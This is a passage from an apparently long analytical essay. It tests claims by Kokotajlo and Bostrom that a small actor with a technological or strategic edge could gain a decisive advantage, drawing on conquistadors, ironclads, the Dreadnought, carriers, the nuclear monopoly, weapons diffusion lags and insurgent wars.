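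That comment understates the value of steel and horses. Inca weapons rarely penetrated Spanish armour, and Inca soldiers had never faced cavalry. But these advantages had limits. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. He besieged Cuzco but could not take it, and his followers gradually left him.

Afonso de Albuquerque faced enemies who already had guns, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. He planned to control trade in the Indian Ocean by seizing its main ports. In 1510 he took Goa, on the west coast of India, with the help of a local privateer named Timoji. The sultan who ruled it drove him out within months, but he retook it the same year. In 1511 he captured Malacca, a rich trading city on the Malay Peninsula, and in 1515 he secured Hormuz at the mouth of the Persian Gulf.

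The Portuguese had no clear lead in weapons on land. The historian Roger Lee de Jesus finds that both sides used guns in similar ways and adapted to new methods of fighting. Albuquerque's main advantage was at sea, where his ships carried heavy guns and could choose when and where to attack. Fortresses then let small garrisons hold what he had taken. Portugal kept Hormuz until 1622, Malacca until 1641 and Goa until 1961.

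Kokotajlo overstates Albuquerque's success in writing that he completed his plan by 1513. An attack on the Indian port of Calicut failed in 1510, and in 1513 Albuquerque failed to take Aden, which controlled the entrance to the Red Sea. Asian merchants kept using the Red Sea route, and by the middle of the century large amounts of pepper were again reaching Egypt. The Portuguese gained a profitable share of the trade, but they never controlled all of it or conquered the large states inland.

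### Testing the argument

Kokotajlo thinks technology alone cannot explain the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He attributes the rest to the invaders' skill in strategy and diplomacy, gained from earlier expeditions. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had no experience of such invaders and misjudged them.

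Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Old World diseases were the main cause of European victories in the Americas. Kokotajlo first qualified his conclusion as applying "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew the qualification after reading three history books. His main reply was that even if disease had reduced an empire's strength by 90%, a force that had faced odds of 10,000 to one would still have faced 1,000 to one. Barnett answered that a society that loses so many people also loses its chain of command, so its strength may fall by far more than its population.

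In Mexico, the timing favours Kokotajlo, since Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and allied with the Tlaxcalans before smallpox arrived, but in Peru it favours Barnett, since the epidemic led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Disease probably mattered most after the victories. Native populations fell for about a century, by 80% or more in central Mexico on many estimates, so the Spaniards' former allies and subjects grew weaker while settlers kept arriving. In India and China, where there was no such collapse, Europeans held little beyond ports for the next two centuries. They did gain larger territories elsewhere in Asia, in Siberia, the Philippines and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka).

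Native allies are a more serious problem for the claim about resources. An expedition of 500 that recruits 100,000 soldiers does not win with 500 men's worth of resources. Its small size still matters, because even a small newcomer can decide a contest between two large, nearly equal sides. Suppose one coalition has 100,000 warriors and its enemy has 110,000. If m in the contest formula is 5, the smaller coalition has a 38% chance of winning. If the newcomer persuades 20,000 of the enemy's warriors to change sides, the chance rises to 81%.

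This does not explain why the Spaniards ended up ruling their allies. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the quarrels among the Spaniards, who fought each other in both Mexico and Peru, and he thinks cunning is only part of the answer. The allies distrusted both the Aztecs and each other, and the Spaniards could bring in more men, horses and weapons by sea, while their opponents had no way to attack Spain. A count of local resources at the moment of landing leaves out these reinforcements, although Kokotajlo is right that Spain sent only a small part of its strength.

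Kokotajlo also denies that he chose only convenient cases. Three conquerors from the same small region defeated three sets of opponents within a few decades, which seems unlikely to be luck, and he says that he found Albuquerque only after predicting that a third example would exist. But a search for successful conquerors leaves out the ones who failed. The conquests also weren't independent, since Pizarro could copy Cortés.

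He adds that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success, but the historical record contradicts this. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, led about 300 men inland from the Florida coast in 1528, and only four returned to Spanish territory. Hernando de Soto took about 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States from 1539 to 1543. He and about half of his men died, and the expedition conquered nothing. In southern Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553. They adopted horses and learned to stop cavalry with long pikes, and after an uprising in 1598 they destroyed every Spanish town on the mainland south of the Biobío river or forced its inhabitants to leave.

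## New warships that made existing fleets obsolete

The Spaniards in Mexico and Peru had weapons that their opponents could not make. When rival states can all make a new weapon, it can cut the value of their existing arsenals almost to zero, but it leaves their shipyards, steelworks, credit and trained crews intact. The state that can build more each year is therefore likely to lead afterwards.

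Suppose the leading navy has 40 ships and launches 4 a year, while its rival has 20 and launches 2. A new type of ship then makes all the existing ones obsolete. If both navies start building it at once, at the same rates as before, the leader loses its 20-ship advantage but is two ships ahead after a year and 20 ahead after ten. If the rival starts three years before the leader, it stays ahead until year 6.

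| End of year | Old ships keep their value | New type, both start at once | New type, leader starts three years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52 to 26 | 12 to 6 | 0 to 6 |
| 6 | 64 to 32 | 24 to 12 | 12 to 12 |
| 10 | 80 to 40 | 40 to 20 | 28 to 20 |

In general, if a leader builds F ships a year and starts L years after a rival that builds f a year, the leader catches up L·F/(F − f) years after the rival's start. If the rival builds faster, the leader never catches up. With the building rates swapped, the rival would have needed ten years to match the leader's fleet of old ships, but the innovation puts it ahead immediately.

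A rival that builds ships more slowly but introduces a new type first has only a few years to use its lead. Whether that is long enough depends on how much better the new ships are. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a post about gradually accelerating AI progress, Kokotajlo (2019) claims that more than once in history, one ship of a new type could have defeated all the ships of the old type combined. His examples are steam-powered iron ships and the battleship *Dreadnought*, and he concludes that a country 30 years ahead of the others could have conquered the world.

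Under Lanchester's square law, one new ship fighting n old ships at once needs more than n² times the quality of each to win, or more than 2,500 times against a fleet of fifty. If it can fight them one at a time, 50 times is enough. If the old ships' guns cannot hurt it, it is limited only by its fuel, its ammunition and its ability to catch them.

### Ironclads

In 1855 Britain had about 70 sailing ships of the line, the largest wooden warships, and France had about 35. Steam engines had already begun to make these fleets obsolete. According to StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870*, Britain had 58 steam-powered ships of the line in 1860 and France had 49. Britain's lead was therefore about 1.2 to one in steam-powered ships, down from about two to one in sailing ships five years earlier.

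In March 1858 France ordered *Gloire* and two sister ships, which had wooden hulls covered with iron plates about 12 cm thick. *Gloire* entered service in August 1860. In May 1859 Britain ordered *Warrior*, which had an iron hull as well as armour and entered service in August 1861. Britain was therefore 14 months behind France in ordering and about a year behind in service.

Lambert explains in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865* that Britain accepted this delay on purpose. It had much more shipbuilding capacity than France and expected to outbuild the French whenever it needed to. The navy had designed a wooden-hulled ironclad by March 1858 but did not want to start an arms race. Even after ordering *Warrior*, it ordered three more wooden battleships as a hedge until it could test her at sea.

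The new ships also favoured Britain because it could obtain iron much more easily than timber. A British review in 1858 found that France had stockpiled 133,000 loads of shipbuilding timber and Britain only 70,000, according to *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011). This shortage would have slowed British construction if wood had remained the main material. France kept using wooden hulls for most of its ironclads because they were cheap and needed no new yards, but these hulls could carry less armour and rotted quickly behind the plates.

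The French plan took account of Britain's ability to build more ships. Lambert argues that France built its early ironclads to attack dockyards, especially Portsmouth, rather than to fight other fleets. Old coastal guns could do little against armour, so a few ships might have destroyed the yards on which British naval power depended. Napoleon III hoped this threat would make Britain support his plans to redraw the map of Europe. Britain responded by fortifying the dockyards and building ironclads, and by mid-1860 France was planning more floating batteries to defend its own coast. In late 1861 Napoleon gave up his power to raise extra money without the legislature's consent, which slowed the programme. Ironclads that France ordered in 1860 were not finished until 1865 to 1867.

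| Year | French ironclads in commission | British ironclads in commission |
|---|---|---|
| 1862 | 5 | 4 |
| 1863 | 5 | 5 |
| 1864 | 5 | 11 |
| 1866 | 10 | 21 |
| 1868 | 15 | 27 |
| 1870 | 16 | 34 |

These figures come from StrategyPage, which gives no sources. They are unreliable for the first years, since they include a finished British ironclad in 1860, when *Warrior* was not yet ready, but the later trend is clear enough. By the same count, Britain laid down 25 ironclads from 1859 to 1863 and France 16 from 1858 to 1863. Ten years after *Gloire* entered service, Britain had more than twice as many ironclads as France, a larger lead than it had held in wooden steamships. But Russia completed 23 ironclads in this period, many of them small coastal vessels, so France and Russia together had more than Britain.

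The French artillery officer Henri-Joseph Paixhans predicted in 1822 that Britain would copy any new warship. He still thought it worthwhile for France to build small, armoured steamers with shell-firing guns. They would need few experienced seamen, so they would have devalued Britain's large population of sailors as well as its existing fleet. Breemer notes that Paixhans was wrong about the seamen, since skilled crews became more important after the age of sail.

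The best test of one new ship against several old ones came in the American Civil War. On 8 March 1862 the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* attacked a Union squadron at Hampton Roads, Virginia, and sank two wooden warships. A third, *Minnesota*, ran aground on the way to help them. The wooden ships' guns could not pierce *Virginia*'s armour, and only a handful of her crew died, against more than 200 Union sailors. But dusk and a falling tide stopped her before she could destroy *Minnesota*, and she had lost her ram and the use of two guns. She could not have chased the rest of the Union navy, because her top speed was about six knots and she was poorly suited to the open sea. The battle supports Kokotajlo's claim for a squadron trapped in shallow water, but not for a whole fleet.

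The Union's ironclad, *Monitor*, arrived that evening and fought *Virginia* to a draw the next day. Her builders had needed less than five months from order to commissioning. The Confederates blew up *Virginia* in May, when they lost her base. Union yards later built dozens of ironclads, while the South, which had little industry, finished about twenty.

### *Dreadnought* and the race with Germany

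Britain made its own fleet obsolete in December 1906, when it commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*. History of War's *British Battleship Classes of the First World War* counts fifty modern British battleships in 1905, when Germany had fewer than twenty. Most of the British ships had four 12-inch guns and could reach 18 knots. *Dreadnought*, laid down in October 1905, had ten 12-inch guns and could reach 21 knots.

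Critics accused Britain of throwing away its lead. Sir Frederick Richards, a former professional head of the navy, complained that the Admiralty had labelled the whole fleet obsolete when it practically equalled all the other navies combined. David Lloyd George, the finance minister, said in 1908 that Britain had started the race although it didn't need such ships and nobody else was building them. The critics were right that the side with the most old ships loses the most when those ships become worthless.

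But other countries were close to building such ships. The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* notes that Japan laid down *Satsuma* five months before *Dreadnought*. Japan planned for all her heavy guns to be 12-inch, but could not obtain enough and fitted some smaller ones. An Italian designer had published plans for a ship with twelve 12-inch guns in 1903, and American officers were working on similar ideas. If another navy had finished such a ship first, Britain's old ships would still have lost value, and Britain would have had to catch up.

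According to Ross in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, the historian John Brooks argues that the Admiralty should have kept its old policy of letting others innovate and then outbuilding them. In his view, *Dreadnought* forced Germany to respond, while another ordinary battleship would have delayed the race at no risk. German designers considered no more than four heavy guns per ship until they heard about *Dreadnought*. Ross replies that Brooks misses the purpose of Admiral John Fisher, who ran the navy. Fisher expected submarines and fast, heavily armed cruisers to replace battleships, and *Dreadnought* was a step towards those cruisers because she tested their turbine engines and uniform guns. He also hoped that building her quickly would make rivals hesitate. Germany did not hesitate for long, which supports Brooks on this point.

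Alfred von Tirpitz, the German navy minister, decided to match the British programme in the autumn of 1905, before *Dreadnought* was afloat. Germany's first dreadnought entered service only in October 1909, when Britain already had four, plus three battlecruisers, which had similar guns but were faster and had thinner armour. Germany had no modern design ready and had to enlarge the canal between its two coasts to let the bigger ships through.

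Germany then nearly matched Britain's building rate. A law of 1908 raised its programme to four large ships a year, which Britain had long treated as its own normal rate. The British Admiralty had proposed ordering only two in late 1907, but after a public outcry the government approved eight in 1909. Ships ordered in those years made up most of the two fleets when war began in August 1914. Britain then had 20 dreadnought battleships and 9 battlecruisers. Counts for Germany range from 17 to 22 for the two types combined, partly because some include ships that were not yet ready.

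Britain's lead over Germany had therefore fallen from more than 2.5 to one in 1905 to between 1.3 and 1.7 to one. The lead grew again during the war, as British yards worked faster and Germany concentrated on its army and submarines. At the battle of Jutland in May 1916, nearly ten years after *Dreadnought* entered service, Britain had 37 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany had 21. Britain had kept its lead, at great expense, because it could afford to build more ships. Fisher's critics were right that Britain had lost some of its margin, but the German programme explains more of the loss than *Dreadnought* does, because Germany had been expanding its fleet since 1898.

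The old ships also kept some of their value. History of War puts *Dreadnought*'s firepower at about two and a half times that of an earlier battleship. By that measure, Britain's fifty old battleships were still worth 20 dreadnoughts, and Germany's were worth seven or eight. In the worked example, if each old ship is worth 0.4 of a new one, the leader starts with the equivalent of 16 new ships to the rival's 8, and it never falls behind even if it starts building three years late. But old ships tie up crews and money. Fisher scrapped many of the oldest ones to man new ships, and some newspapers attacked him for it.

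*Dreadnought* could not have defeated the old fleet alone. She had 2.5 times the firepower of an old battleship and about the same ability to survive hits, so under the square law she would have been an even match for 1.6 of them. She could have used her extra speed to keep her distance, but she carried only about 800 shells for her main guns. At Jutland about 3% of heavy shells hit their targets. At that rate she would have scored about 24 hits before running out, too few to sink more than a handful of ships in a fleet of fifty. Kokotajlo acknowledges a similar limit for aircraft, saying their kills would depend on how much ammunition they carried. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, Fisher himself saw cost-effectiveness as *Dreadnought*'s main advantage in 1907. The sharp division between ships before and after her owes much to his publicity.

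### Aircraft carriers and battleships

Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and the United States and Japan soon followed. For twenty years, most admirals in all three countries expected carriers to scout for their own battleships and slow enemy battleships. The naval treaties of the 1920s allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five American tons, which gave it a reason to look for another way to win. In December 1941 the United States had 17 battleships to Japan's 10, but Japan had 10 carriers to America's 7 large ones.

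Carriers had their first large success against battleships on the night of 11 November 1940, when 21 slow biplanes from the British carrier *Illustrious* attacked the Italian fleet in the harbour of Taranto. They disabled three of its six battleships, and Britain lost two aircraft. Japan used the same method at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, when about 350 aircraft from six carriers sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbour. Japan lost 29 aircraft.

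These raids are the strongest evidence for Kokotajlo's claim, because at Taranto aircraft from one ship put half of a battle fleet out of action. But the battleships were at anchor in shallow water, and the defenders were unprepared. Two of the three Italian ships returned to service within months, and most of the American ones returned over the next few years. Results in the open sea were mixed. Off Norway in June 1940, two German battleships sank the British carrier *Glorious*, which had no aircraft in the air. Two weeks after Taranto, aircraft from another British carrier attacked Italian battleships and hit none.

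Larger numbers of better aircraft removed most of this doubt. Three days after Pearl Harbor, land-based Japanese bombers sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and battlecruiser *Repulse*, which were under way and able to fire back. In April 1945, nearly 400 American carrier aircraft attacked *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, and sank her, losing about ten of their number. That attack used the aircraft of at least four large carriers against one battleship and her escorts, so even then no one had shown that a single carrier could destroy a fleet.

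At Midway in June 1942, Japan committed 11 battleships and the United States none. American codebreakers had discovered Japan's plan, and aircraft from three American carriers sank four Japanese carriers, while the United States lost one. Most of Japan's battleships were hundreds of kilometres behind its carriers and never came within range. Battleships still had uses during the war, and according to The Runway, a Royal Australian Air Force website, they mainly provided artillery support for landings.

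The United States took six months to reverse Japan's lead, but it had ordered a new class of large carriers in 1940, more than a year before Pearl Harbor. The first entered service at the end of 1942, and 17 had been commissioned by the time Japan surrendered. Japan completed about six large carriers after Midway and could not train pilots fast enough to replace those it lost. In 1950, ten years after Taranto, the United States had by far the largest carrier force, followed by Britain, which had invented the aircraft carrier. Japan had no carriers.

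## How long it takes rivals to copy a decisive weapon

Rival navies copied the ironclad, the dreadnought and the carrier within a few years, so no country had the new ships to itself for long. A monopoly on a weapon changes the order of power only if the diffusion lag, the time rivals need to field an effective version of their own, is longer than the time the owner needs to build enough of the weapon and use it. If the owner needs N weapons, builds q a year and takes u years to use them, the lag L must satisfy

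L > N/q + u

Suppose a state needs 130 weapons to defeat its rival, builds 40 a year and needs six months to fight the campaign. It needs three years and nine months in all, so it has just enough time if the rival takes four years to copy the weapon, but not if the rival takes three. If it misses the deadline, it may still have many more weapons than its rival, but it has to consider the damage that the rival's first few could do.

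### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted a little over four years, but for most of that time the United States had very few bombs. The American figures below come from the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), and the Soviet figures come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a list from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP.

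| Year | American bombs in stock | Built that year | Combined power (kilotons of TNT) | Soviet bombs in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 180 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 260 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1,250 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4,190 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9,530 | 5 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher American figures, such as 32 bombs for 1947 and 110 for 1948. Even by that count, the United States had only a few dozen bombs two years into its monopoly. Few people knew the size of the stockpile at the time. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that governed the American nuclear programme, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". He said only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew, according to the Federation of American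 Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

The bombs were also hard to deliver. The first delivery system was a B-29 bomber carrying a single bomb (Norris 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). To reach Soviet cities, the B-29s needed bases in Europe or Asia and had to get past Soviet fighters.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe. The American stockpile passed 133 bombs only in 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Winning would therefore probably have taken more bombs than the United States could build before its monopoly ended.

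One reader disputed this in the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group, arguing that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities at once and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. A third pointed out that a government would be unlikely to accept an even chance of destruction for an even chance of ruling the world. The Harmon committee's estimate supports the second reader, at least for the stockpile of 1949.

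American leaders did not try to conquer the Soviet Union, and their atomic monopoly gave them limited influence over it. Communist governments took full control of eastern Europe in these years, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. The United States sent B-29s to Britain during the blockade as a warning, although those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

Spies shortened the lag only a little. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that this saved one or two years. Kokotajlo points out that even with spies inside the American project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb. Its engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors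 and chemical plants.

The bombing of Japan also sped up the Soviet programme. It proved that the weapon worked, and two weeks after Hiroshima Stalin set up a committee with sweeping powers to build one. The online essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats this as a clear case of one state's project provoking its rival's. A monopoly may therefore end sooner if it frightens rivals into speeding up their own programmes.

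After 1949 the United States kept a large lead in numbers, with about 60 times as many bombs as the Soviet Union in 1950 and five times as many in 1965. Norris lists later American technical advances, including the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads and more accurate missiles. He concludes that the Soviet Union eventually matched them all, and that American superiority "could never be sustained or taken advantage of". The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* calls nuclear weapons a binary technology, which a state either has or does not have. That description fits 1947, when having 13 bombs was very different from having a thousand, less well than it fits the years after the Soviet Union had enough bombs to retaliate.

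### Other races of the twentieth century

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tabulates several technology races in *Superintelligence* (2014) to judge whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world if it chose to. The dates below mark the first successful test or flight, except for multiple warheads, where they mark deployment.

| Technology | First state | Second state | Lag |
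|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | under 1 month |
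| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | about 5 years |

These lags are short because both states were already working on most of these technologies when one of them succeeded. States that started later or had less money took much longer. France tested its first atomic bomb 15 years after the United States did, and China 19 years after.

Several of the lags would be longer if the second state had to match the first state's performance. The Soviet device of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviets tested a hydrogen bomb of the modern type only in November 1955, three years after the American test. The first American in space made a 15-minute flight without entering orbit, and another ten months passed before an American orbited the Earth.

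### Money and organisational change

The lag also varies because some states can adopt a weapon and others cannot. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) argues that a state needs both the money to buy or build an innovation and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. If an innovation costs too much, a state looks for an alternative, such as an alliance with a country that has it. If an innovation requires a major reorganisation, fewer states adopt it, and those that do keep their advantage longer.

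To build a carrier force, a navy must pay for the ships and aircraft, train pilots and deck crews, and learn to command a fleet that fights beyond the horizon. The Soviet Union copied the atomic bomb in four years but had no carrier for conventional jet fighters until about 1990. China commissioned its first carrier in 2012, 94 years after Britain completed the first one with a full-length deck. Some of this delay was by choice, because both countries expected to fight mainly on land and had less use for carriers.

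An atomic bomb costs a great deal, but a government can build one in a few special plants without reorganising its whole army. This helps to explain how China could test one in 1964, when it was still very poor. Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, is cheap, but a group with long-established methods may find it hard to change them.

Horowitz uses a terrorist group's age to measure its flexibility because he thinks older groups are more rigid. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue in an exchange on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF that size would be a better measure. The choice is important because Horowitz's theory can predict who will adopt an innovation only if researchers can measure flexibility beforehand.

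### Britain's bans on exporting machines and skills

During the Industrial Revolution, Britain tried to slow rivals' copying by law. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists acts from 1695 to 1799 that restricted the export of textile machinery, metalworking tools and other equipment, or the recruitment of skilled workers to go abroad. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, shows that by the 1780s the rules covered parts, models and plans as well as whole machines. According to another Gazette notice, a captain who knowingly let banned tools aboard his ship faced a £100 fine.

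Workers who moved abroad could still take the knowledge with them. Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered cotton-spinning frame in 1769. Samuel Slater learned to run such machines in a Derbyshire mill, and in 1787 he read in a Philadelphia newspaper about a £100 bounty for a machine designer, according to the BBC's *Industrial espionage*. He sailed to America in 1789 and had Arkwright-type machines spinning cotton in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, 21 years after the patent. A German manufacturer had already opened such a mill near Düsseldorf about 14 years after the patent.

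Jeremy finds that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. He quotes an 1817 letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who had left England with his cutlery tools. When customs officers in Boston asked how he had got away without swearing a false oath, Mearbeck quoted a line of verse that blames whoever demands the oath. They laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

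In 1824 Parliament allowed skilled workers to emigrate but kept most of the ban on exporting machines. Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* records a speaker in the House of Commons complaining in 1826 that British firms had to turn away foreign orders worth £20,000 while their best machine makers emigrated to build the same products abroad. Babbage, in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, first published in 1832, argued that the ban sacrificed the makers of machines to the manufacturers who used them. Some of those manufacturers wanted to keep the ban, and a Nottingham petition of 1825, recorded in Hansard, praised the advantages of "exclusive possession". Parliament finally repealed the ban in 1843.

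The bans did not stop copying, but nobody knows how quickly it would have happened without them. The lags of 14 and 21 years are longer than most in the Cold War races, and the risk of fines and arrest may have contributed. America's small cotton industry also contributed, as it had few people who could build or run the machines before Slater arrived.

### Whether copying has become harder

One trained worker could carry enough knowledge to build a spinning machine. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the most advanced weapons are now too complex for this. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. An aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs of parts that might interfere with each other, and one with 300,000 has 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have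 to find the ones that do. Software has also grown, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015.

Gilli and Gilli conclude from this that a copier now needs its own laboratories, test facilities and skilled workers before it can use stolen designs. They also conclude that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people gain it from experience and can't fully write it down. This knowledge is spread across many teams, so stealing designs doesn't transfer it.

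They illustrate the first point with Soviet submarines. The John Walker spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to produce them. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union suitable machines in breach of Western export controls. Later Soviet submarines were quieter, although analysts dispute how much the machines contributed. If a rival can buy the capability it lacks, its lag may last only until someone agrees to sell.

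Their main evidence is a comparison of Germany's response to *Dreadnought* with China's attempts to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany had a comparable battleship in service within three years. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 only in 2017, with engines and stealth that many Western analysts considered inferior. China had considerable help. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli note that the basic science of stealth had been public since 1962 and that China could study the wreck of an American F-117 shot down in 1999. China also spied on a large scale. But stealth required very precise manufacturing, because three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface could ruin it.

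Japan's battleships and fighter jets allow a comparison within one country. In 1905 Japan bought most of its warships from Britain, but by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than Britain's. In the 1980s and 1990s it was a leader in high technology and had worked with American weapons makers for decades. Even so, its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on, and cost at least twice as much.

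Comparing Germany with China gives only weak evidence that more complex weapons take longer to copy. Germany in 1906 had one of the world's strongest steel industries and already built battleships, while China in the 1990s was a poor country with an outdated aircraft industry. China's weaker starting point may therefore explain part of its longer lag. The Soviet Union took only four years to copy the atomic bomb, probably the most demanding weapons project of its time. Two cases, each about a single weapon, aren't enough to separate the effect of complexity from the effect of the starting point.

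The gap also depends on the weapon. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025), an opinion article, counts 27 years in which the United States had the B-2 and China had not deployed a stealth bomber. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a column on the Gillis' article, objects that much of the military technology that spreads between states is far easier to master, such as cruise missiles. China has moved ahead in some areas. Trimble reports in *The Weekly Debrief* that since 2015 China has deployed an air-to-air missile with a longer range than Raytheon's most advanced one, and fielded a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon before the United States did.

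Copying has therefore probably slowed for weapons that combine many advanced parts and rely on long experience, but there is little sign of a general slowdown. A rival may also be able to counter a weapon without copying it. Gilli and Gilli accept that countermeasures can cancel the benefit of an innovation, but note that a state still needs its own aircraft or submarines to do what those weapons do. For instance, a missile that can shoot down tanker aircraft far from the front would reduce the value of a stealth fighter that depends on tankers for fuel, even if the missile's maker took decades to build such a fighter.

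## How insurgents defeat great powers

A weaker side can also win without copying its opponent's weapons. Neither the Viet Minh, who ended French rule in Vietnam in 1954, nor the Taliban, who retook Kabul in 2021, had an air force. Both had far fewer resources than the great power they fought, and both kept fighting until it withdrew.

### The record since 1800

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), examined about 200 wars from 1800 to 2003 in which one side had at least ten times the power of the other. He measured power by multiplying population by the size of the armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, which left a ratio of at least five to one.

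A ten-to-one advantage in power is less lopsided than it sounds, because the measure multiplies population by number of soldiers. A country with 32 million people and 320,000 soldiers has about ten times the power of one with 10 million people and 100,000 soldiers, although it has only 3.2 times as many of each.

The stronger side won 71.5% of these wars, but its success rate fell in each successive half-century. The last column of the table shows the share of wars in which the two sides used opposite kinds of strategy, which is how Arreguín-Toft explains the decline. That column comes from his 2001 article of the same title, which covers slightly fewer wars.

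| Period | Wars | Stronger side won | Opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

The weaker side did not win all the other wars, because Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars, such as the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, as defeats for the stronger side. The kinds of war also changed. Many in the nineteenth century were European conquests in Africa and Asia, while many after 1945 were attempts to hold on to colonies. Arreguín-Toft accepts that the colonial wars may be a special case, but replies that something must still have outweighed the colonial powers' larger resources.

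His measure of power also leaves out wealth and technology. The outcomes he records imply that he counted China as the "strong" side when it lost to Britain and France in 1860, to France in 1885 and to Japan in 1895. China had far more people than any of these countries, but they had modern warships and industry. Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per person, would make these defeats much less surprising. Some of the upsets in the data are therefore victories of richer countries over more populous ones, and have little to do with insurgents.

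### Matching and opposite strategies

Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends mainly on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect strategy aims to destroy its will to fight. For the weaker side, the indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, in which small groups avoid pitched battles and wear the enemy down. For the stronger side, it is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly by attacking civilians. This category includes most strategic bombing.

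| Stronger side's strategy | Weaker side fights conventionally | Weaker side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on enemy forces | stronger side wins quickly | weaker side wins a long war |
| Barbarism | weaker side wins a long war | stronger side wins |

When two regular armies fight, nothing protects the weaker one from its opponent's greater strength. Guerrillas can refuse battle, so the stronger side loses years and soldiers chasing them, and often kills civilians, which brings the guerrillas new recruits. The stronger side can defeat guerrillas by deliberately attacking civilians, because guerrillas depend on the population for food, information and shelter. Arreguín-Toft's example is Russia's conquest of the Caucasus between 1830 and 1859. The Russians could not beat fighters who ambushed their columns and vanished into the forests of Chechnya, so they cut down the forests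 and then shelled the mountain strongholds. He argues that bombing civilians fails against a regular army because it takes a long time and tends to stiffen resistance.

In Arreguín-Toft's data, the stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy, and the weaker side won 63% of those in which they used opposite kinds. Wars between opposite strategies lasted 4.9 years on average, against 2.7 years for the rest. Arreguín-Toft attributes the stronger side's declining success to imitation. After 1945, the major powers trained for fast tank warfare, while rebels in Algeria, Malaya, Cuba and elsewhere studied Mao Zedong's long guerrilla war in China.

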